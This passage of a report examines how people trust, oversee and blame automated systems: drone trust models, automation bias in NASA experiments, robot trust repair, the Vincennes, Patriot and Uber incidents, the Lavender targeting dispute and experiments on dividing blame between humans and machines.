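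Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from a questionnaire completed before the experiment. Seven of the 28 characteristics they measured differed between the groups. Disbelievers, for example, tended to score higher on neuroticism, and oscillators on extraversion. With 28 characteristics, one or two such differences would be likely to appear by chance. A decision tree based on the seven put people in the right group 70% of the time. That may be little better than always guessing the largest group, which would be right 67% of the time if two-thirds of people belonged to it. An army would therefore be unwise to use this method to choose drone operators.

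The model also assumes that a person learns straight after each task whether the machine succeeded, but crews that use targeting software often don't find out. Counting outcomes also misses some changes in trust, since Webb and Hunt add that trust can change without any success or failure, for instance when a robot moves away from its team or people lose track of what it is doing.

### What teammates pass on

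In a team, people also form opinions of machines they have never used. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the model to several people and several robots. (The name stands for "trust inference and propagation".) A person's own experience changes *a* and *b* as before. When a teammate reports how much they trust a robot, the listener compares this with their own trust. If the teammate's trust is higher, the listener's *a* grows by

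*w* × (trust in the teammate) × (teammate's trust in the robot − own trust in the robot).

If the teammate's trust is lower, *b* grows in the same way, by an amount that depends on the size of the gap and a separate weight. A report therefore has more influence when the listener trusts the person giving it and when it differs a lot from what the listener already thinks.

Suppose Ana has never used the team's second drone and starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4. Ben, whom she trusts at 0.80, tells her his trust in it is 0.90. If *w* is 5, she adds 5 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 1.2 to *a*, and her trust rises from 0.60 to 0.64. If Ben had instead reported trust of 0.20, and the weight for bad reports were also 5, she would have added 1.6 to *b* and her trust would have fallen to 0.52.

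Five identical reports from Ben would raise Ana's trust to 0.73, as much as the five successes in the earlier example, even if he hadn't flown the drone since the first report. This happens because the formula counts a repeated opinion as new evidence. People often make the same mistake, so the model may be realistic in this respect, but it is a bad way to learn about a drone. Two teammates who keep reassuring each other could both become confident based on a single good flight.

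Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model with 15 pairs of people who shared two drones. Its error was 0.057 for one drone and 0.082 for the other, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that used only each person's own experience. So people's ratings seem to reflect what their partners told them.

The improvement is weaker evidence for this particular formula. These errors measure how closely the model fits ratings the researchers already had, whereas Guo and Yang's earlier figure of 0.072 came from predicting ratings in advance. The larger model also adds two parameters, the weights on good and bad reports, and adding parameters nearly always makes a fit closer. Using the first ten sessions to predict the rest would be a better test. Pairs are also the simplest teams. In a squad of eight, Ana might hear about the same flight from three people and count it three times.

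### When one of several drones is faulty

Trust can also spread from one machine to another. If one drone in a group performs badly, its operator may lose trust in the rest, an effect researchers call the pull-down effect. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while performing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

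Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes how Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for the same effect in experienced fighter pilots. Thirteen pilots, some of them retired, supervised four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. They watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one of the drones was faulty, but the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly.

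Lyons called his sample "pretty small" and said that others need to repeat the study. With 13 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. The result suggests that the effect isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that military experience prevents it. The pilots had to inspect each drone and pick one, which probably encouraged them to judge the drones individually. Keller and Rice's participants had to keep up with a tracking task and had less reason to compare their aids. Researchers could give the pilots' task to students to test whether military experience or the task explains the difference.

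The researchers had also tried to make the drones easier to tell apart by giving some of them different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed. This made no clear difference to the pilots' trust. The faulty drone increased their mental workload, and pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. It isn't clear which caused which, since trusting a drone can save effort, and a drone that needs little attention is easier to trust.

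Whether the pull-down effect is a mistake depends on why the drone failed, although researchers usually treat it as one. If the drone has a bent rotor, its failure is almost no evidence about the others. If its software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles and all four drones run the same software, an operator should trust all four less to identify vehicles, including the three that haven't yet made a mistake. An operator who sees only that a drone has failed can't tell which case applies, so a message about the cause might help more than giving each drone a distinctive name.

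### Does a second person catch the error?

Many safety rules assume that two people will notice more than one person would. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two experiments relevant to this assumption. In the first, 80 students worked through simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, even though the gauges or the map contradicted each one and students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

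These students estimated that the aid's instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The soldier in the invented example would come to believe roughly the same, since weights of 1 and 3 give 0.84 for a machine that is right 94% of the time, though one match with made-up weights proves little. Although the students underestimated the aid, they still followed it when they could see that it was wrong. Lowering their trust further might not have helped much, because they were already suspicious enough to have a reason to check. Overall, the aid did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

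In the second experiment, 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, the pilot held the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work. Overall, crews missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number, but training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed.

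Adding a second person helped surprisingly little, if at all. Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same one about 10% of the time, so a pair should have missed only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, a drop that large would have been easy to detect. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, but it is strong evidence against treating the second person as an independent check.

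There are several possible reasons. Both people may have waited for the same aid to announce an event, and so lapsed at the same time. Each may have left the watching to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people made more than twice as many errors on a watching task in groups of three as they did alone. Or the co-pilots may have been busy with their arithmetic. Giving the co-pilot less other work would help if arithmetic was the cause, but might do nothing if both people were waiting for the aid.

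A crew might also talk less when a machine announces events, because neither person needs to read a gauge aloud. The co-pilot would then lose one of the easiest ways to notice that the pilot is about to act on a wrong instruction. This is plausible, but Skitka counted errors, not conversation, so the results neither support nor refute it.

All these participants were students who had learned the task that day. A parallel NASA study used real pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. But every pilot in that study flew in a two-person crew, so the study can't show whether pilots would have done worse alone.

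A second person who notices an error still has to speak up, and rank can make this harder. *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* reports an experiment in which 17 trainee first officers decided whether to land or to "go around" (break off the landing and try again). They took longer to oppose a captain than to agree with one. But even in the most extreme scenarios, when they knew that the captain had called for a go-around, most of them insisted at least once on continuing to land. The study was small and all the participants were men. It also deliberately paired near-beginners with very senior captains, so the effect of rank is probably weaker in an ordinary crew.

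A private would probably struggle to challenge a targeting recommendation once a commander had accepted it, since this would mean contradicting both the commander and the machine. The cockpit experiment doesn't test this, because the trainees were not dealing with advice from a machine. Staying silent would also differ from the process in the TIP formula, in which Ana comes to trust the drone more because she trusts Ben, since the private may not trust the machine at all.

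### Apologies, explanations and promises

To win back trust after a mistake, a robot could apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or deny that it was at fault. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and followed them with one of these four responses. By the third mistake, none of the responses had fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

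Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). He also led the experiment with 240 people, so the two findings are not entirely independent, but the pooled result is much stronger evidence than any single experiment.

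In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot failed repeatedly by saying one thing while its movements suggested another. People trusted it less if it had broken a promise than if it had only given a general apology. A broken promise may reduce trust both by showing that the robot still can't do the task and by making people doubt what it says. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, similarly found that failures of competence mainly reduced people's trust in a robot's performance, while failures of integrity did more harm to their moral trust in it. After either kind of failure, people were more uncomfortable when the robot denied fault than when it apologised or offered compensation.

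Fully restoring trust may not be the right goal. If a detector misses a mine, the soldier learns something true about it, and an apology that restored trust to its old level without any change to the detector would encourage overtrust. The small effect of apologies may therefore be partly a good thing, because it suggests that people are not easily persuaded to disregard what they have seen.

An explanation is different because it can contain useful information. A soldier who learns that the detector missed the mine because its sensor was caked in mud can clean the sensor and trust the detector less on wet ground, but as much as before on a dry road. This might look like a partial repair on a questionnaire about general trust, even though the soldier now knows better when to rely on the machine. Studies of repair would be more useful if they measured both how far people's trust recovered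 and whether they could predict the next failure.

Webb and Hunt also argue that repair is only part of the problem. They suggest keeping trust "good enough" for the task, which sometimes means lowering it before anything has gone wrong, for example when a robot is entering conditions that don't suit it. Another option is to give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust in the robot. To time these changes, a system would have to estimate trust during the mission, and one sign they propose is how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. Measuring this wouldn't require anyone to stop and fill in a questionnaire, but a soldier might also stay close to a robot because the path is narrow, or because the soldier doesn't trust it enough to let it out of sight.

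## What went wrong in real incidents, and who was blamed?

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly because officers trusted one another's reports and did not check their own screens. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft after the Army had trained them to trust the system's software. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking down. Investigators of all three incidents found faults in design, training or supervision as well as in the operators' actions, but only the Uber driver faced a criminal charge.

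### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the plane and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, used radar and computers to track many aircraft at once. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

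A comparison of the Aegis recordings with the ship's own report later that day shows that the machine was right. It doesn't show that the crew overrode the machine, as people often say.

| | Aegis recording at launch | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification codes | Mode III 6760 | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |

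But the inquiry found little sign that anybody read the correct data and rejected it, which is what "overrode" suggests. The identification supervisor's equipment showed the Mode II code, which only military aircraft use. He had selected the airliner on his equipment as the plane left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment did not follow it automatically, and for almost 90 seconds he left the equipment receiving signals from the area around the airport. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor, probably trusting a genuine signal from the wrong aircraft, then announced a possible F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas.

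Aegis never labelled the plane an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the inquiry that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. A person had to interpret the plane's climb and Mode III code, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III codes and civilian air routes too.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed on tracking information, kept announcing that the plane was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that stress had made him misperceive whatever didn't fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

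The captain's adviser on air defence passed these reports on as fact. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. A glance at the display in front of him would have shown the plane climbing, so he had an easy way to catch the error. (That he didn't look rests on testimony, because investigators could not recover a record of what he or the captain did at their consoles.)

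Captain Will Rogers learned of the plane about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats, while a jammed gun forced the ship into a sharp turn that threw books and equipment to the floor. His large screens could not show altitude. When one officer called out that the plane might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off when the plane reached that range. It kept coming and did not answer the ship's warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

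The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since a hostile plane could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Fogarty's caution seems right, because even with correct altitudes, Rogers would still have faced an aircraft that wasn't responding and was heading toward him in the middle of a battle.

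The captain of another American ship nearby, the *Sides*, is a clearer case of overtrust in Aegis. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he judged from his own radar that the plane was an airliner. He didn't tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had.

The same history offers an explanation for the altitude reports that puts more of the fault on the system. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131, which the *Sides* was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. If that is what happened, the crew's mistake was believing the system rather than overriding it.

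Fogarty had concluded that no track mix-up occurred, because two aircraft never shared the airliner's number at the same time, but someone could still have used an old number that now belonged to another plane. The inquiry's timeline partly supports the later account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected 4474 and would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Still, an outdated number explains one wrong answer better than it explains the coordinator's repeated reports.

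*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number. It also describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves. The display would probably have helped a sailor who confused altitude with range, but perhaps not one who saw what he expected to see.

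Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist still gave the adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense told Crist to withdraw it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. *Machine Failing* complicates that judgement by placing the *Vincennes* inside Iranian territorial waters, although the ship's crew called them international in radio warnings. Crowe had also wrongly announced at first that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on both points.

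### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The plane did not respond to the battery's electronic identification query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

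The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises eight contributory factors that British investigators found. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery lacked one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's identification system had also failed, most likely because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning.

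The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, so this crew trusted it too much. The rules of engagement also allowed them to fire. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that this largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that took place. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system misidentified only one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, it would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones, which is roughly what happened. Nearly a fifth of the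 targets it presented for firing would then be false, even though it identified almost every aircraft correctly.

The Army already had reason to doubt the identification equipment. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in the region. The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said joint tests had revealed related communications problems as far back as the early 1990s.

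After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from a command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

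In this account, the director's fatal mistake was misjudging how the machine would respond to an order. Being more sceptical of the missile track and knowing which mode the batteries were in would both have helped. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to give people a second look before firing, but it also meant that an order to get ready worked as an order to shoot.

Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account. In the summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook White's plane for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account has the advantage of explaining why the operators made the mistake, which the summary doesn't. But he was recalling the events years later and had warned the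 Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he may have been inclined to see his warnings confirmed.

The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If the same interference misled both batteries, the second report added almost no evidence to the first.

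*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown for not stopping the missile after launch. He thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the *Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand may never have been issued. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young men responsible.

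Hawley's investigation began when a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley came to think this was too much to ask of people. He writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army had cut the training and experience of Patriot crews and certified them largely on drills they could perform by rote. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with a person at the controls. He had a personal stake in that conclusion, but the British investigators and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had prepared its crews.

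### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

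The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement with each change, so it could not properly predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid needless emergency braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving.

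A driver watching the road would have had several seconds to react, compared with a fifth of a second for one relying on the alarm. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It found that Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking at a phone streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on another phone.

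The Safety Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, although a second person did not guarantee safety in the NASA experiments. The Safety Board also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

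Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

The operators' conduct, and not only the difference between civilian courts and armies, may help explain why Vasquez was prosecuted and the Patriot crew was not. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, while Vasquez broke Uber's rule against using a phone at the wheel. A soldier who had been watching television when the missile was fired might also have been prosecuted.

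### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame for the failure of a system that he or she only partly controlled. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The term can still apply when the operator made a real mistake, as long as he or she bears more than a fair share of the blame.

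Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) draws mainly on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' errors and gave too little weight to the systems that had made those errors likely.

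She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that this can happen, but not how often. The official record of Three Mile Island is also more balanced than the public story. The presidential commission criticised the operators' actions but traced them to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room.

The way people explained the *Vincennes* accident fits the idea. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. But Fogarty also recommended changes to the displays, and his superiors defended Rogers's decision. Rogers and his crew received some public blame but almost no formal punishment.

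The Patriot shootdowns fit the crumple zone idea poorly. Investigators looked well beyond the crews, and the closest example is the recommended reprimand of the tactical director. Vasquez's prosecution fits best, because she alone faced criminal charges for a death to which Uber's decisions had contributed. But the Safety Board also criticised Uber at length, which is evidence against a simple version of the idea. Investigators and prosecutors were answering different questions, and a company can contribute to a death without prosecutors being able to show that it committed a crime.

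Blame can also shift over time. When the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew, according to *Machine Failing*. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Sometimes investigators blame the machine from the start. After a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991, Army investigators attributed the failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran.

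Recent investigators have also looked beyond the operators. In December 2025, the US Navy published investigations of four incidents during an aircraft carrier group's deployment (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). In one, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, hours after the group's first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some systemic.

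The military cases suggest a different worry from Elish's. If investigators excuse a crew for following its training, and nobody then holds the people who designed the training to account, the blame doesn't land on the operator or on anyone else. (Who ought to answer in such a case is a separate question.)

### Lavender and the strikes on Iran

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli targeting program, rests mostly on anonymous testimony and official denials, rather than on an inquiry that could compare the officers' actions with their orders and data. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said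 the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Abraham's sources said the army checked a sample of Lavender's output early in the war and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying evidence. If so, army policy permitted quick approvals, and the 20-second figure, even if accurate, doesn't prove that officers trusted Lavender too much.

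Commanders also influenced the outcome by deciding how much certainty to require, the explanation Kahn and colleagues favour. Lavender reportedly scored each person, and somebody had to choose the score at which a person became a target. Suppose a strict cutoff yields 5,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, and a looser one yields 20,000, of which 15% are wrong. Loosening the cutoff raises the number of wrongly marked people from 250 to 3,000 before any officer reviews the names. A reviewer who checks only a target's sex would catch few of these errors.

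The threshold explanation doesn't fully clear the officers. Commanders can set a loose threshold because they expect reviewers to catch the mistakes, while reviewers approve quickly because they assume the threshold has already removed the doubtful cases. Each would then be relying on a check that the other wasn't making. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would need the written orders, the thresholds in force on particular days and a record of what officers opened before they approved a strike.

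Less is established about the American strikes on Iran in 2026. The published totals show how many targets US forces struck with Maven's help, and Feldstein's remark suggests that operators of such systems have little time for review. Neither is an official finding that a particular strike went wrong because someone trusted the software. A high rate of strikes could just as easily result from orders to approve targets quickly as from operators believing whatever the screen showed.

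## Whom do people blame in experiments, and who ought to answer for the harm?

People who read about an accident often blame both the machine and its operator, but they tend to blame the human more when both made a mistake. Belgian cadets said they felt less responsible for simulated strikes when software advised them, although their decisions hardly changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether fear of blame makes soldiers defer to a machine or reject it. Some philosophers argue that a weapon could be so independent that nobody would be responsible for the people it killed. That would be a serious problem if such a machine killed prisoners deliberately, but honest mistakes by human soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody deserves much blame.

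### Two drivers and one crash

Real incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one operator faced charges and another didn't. Researchers can instead invent a crash and change one detail at a time. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies in which people read that a car had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had two drivers, one driving and one watching, ready to take over, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame each driver deserved or how far each had caused the death.

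In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. The table shows roughly how the 382 participants in the second study rated a car that a machine drove while a human supervised. The figures are averages calculated from the study's regression model.

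| What went wrong | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The human wrongly took over from a machine on a safe course | 82 | 21 |
| The machine headed for the pedestrian and the human didn't step in | 68 | 57 |

The ratings in the bottom row add up to 125 because participants were not dividing a fixed amount of blame. This seems reasonable, since the machine steered toward a person and the human failed to stop it, and neither fault reduces the other. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe "cause selection", or identifying which elements caused a bad outcome, as a critical first step in establishing liability. But an outcome can have two causes, as in this case, where the pedestrian would have lived if either fault had been avoided.

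When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both did, humans received about 17 points more blame than machines in each of the first two studies. Machines seemed to receive less blame when they shared the car with a human. In the first study, a machine at the wheel received a blame score of 57 when a human was supervising it and 68 when a second machine was, though it behaved the same way in both cases. Some participants may have fairly blamed one manufacturer for two faulty machines, but that doesn't explain why humans received more blame than the machines they shared a car with. Perceived competence doesn't explain it either. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people rated the human and machine drivers as equally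 competent.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries would be too lenient toward the makers of faulty cars, and suggest that federal law may have to set safety standards instead. Their own later results weaken this case a little. The gap between humans and machines was only 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and 2.6 points in the fifth and largest study, which had 2,000 participants. The bias is probably real, but its size evidently depends a lot on the story. Jurors also hear far more evidence than a short description of a crash provides.

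### What changes the division of blame

Some experiments vary how independently the machine acts. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) was among the first studies of how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people hold responsible. In a later experiment, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan told some participants that a robot was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. These participants usually blamed the robot, according to NC State, the researchers' university. Gillan calls the finding "somewhat intuitive" but says employers may find it harder to hold staff accountable if there is a robot to blame.

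People also blame humans and machines differently for the same military decision. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) ran three surveys about a human drone pilot, an AI and an autonomous drone. Each agent had to either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable judging the AI morally and 51% the drone. More than 80% of these people thought the agent should launch, whichever agent they judged. Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarize this line of research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and likewise conclude that people impose the same norms on humans and machines.

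Whether the agent launched or cancelled a strike affected blame differently for the human than for the machines. The researchers suggest that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a military organisation whose approval can justify a decision. If so, permission excuses a pilot more than it excuses a drone. The finding leaves out nearly half of the people asked about the drone, because they didn't think moral judgement applied to it. Those people might put all the blame on whoever sent the drone.

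*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) summarises other experiments in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. The difference was smaller when the robot looked or behaved more like a person.

No comparable experiment seems to have asked soldiers or officers to divide the blame. The closest evidence from a uniformed service comes from 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked the staff to imagine riding in an ambulance that drives itself without anyone on board needing to touch the wheel or pedals, and then to choose who would be most responsible for a crash.

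On an ordinary trip, 21 of the 34 people chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. On an emergency run, the numbers were 19, nine and six. The 18 people who chose the crew both times gave the crew about 85% of the responsibility.

These people assigned most of the responsibility to themselves and their colleagues, even though they wouldn't be steering the vehicle. They trusted the ambulance less on emergency runs, but their answers about who was responsible hardly changed. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that the answers may reflect professional roles, meaning that a crew feels responsible for its ambulance whoever is driving. That is plausible, but the question about ordinary trips always came first, so some people may have repeated their answer. Some may also have imagined that a crew member could take over. The sample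 is too small and too local to show what emergency workers in general believe.

Perceived control seems to matter. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite work by Zhai and colleagues, who found that people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. But people still assign some responsibility to a passenger in a fully automated car, partly because they expect the passenger to foresee that harm is possible. Awad and colleagues similarly suggested in 2018 that getting into the car may look like accepting some of the responsibility.

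All of this research concerns machines that people supervise or machines that act alone. Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame?* that little is known about how people divide blame when a human and a machine each act autonomously and both contribute to the harm. One example would be a squad and an armed robot firing on the same building.

### How responsible do operators feel?

An operator may feel more or less responsible than other people consider them to be. Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own action the "sense of agency". They can ask people about it directly, but people may give the answer that makes them look good, so researchers often use an indirect measure as well. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to press the key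 than when something else caused the movement, an effect called intentional binding. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds, an estimate of 350 would indicate a stronger sense of agency than an estimate of 400.

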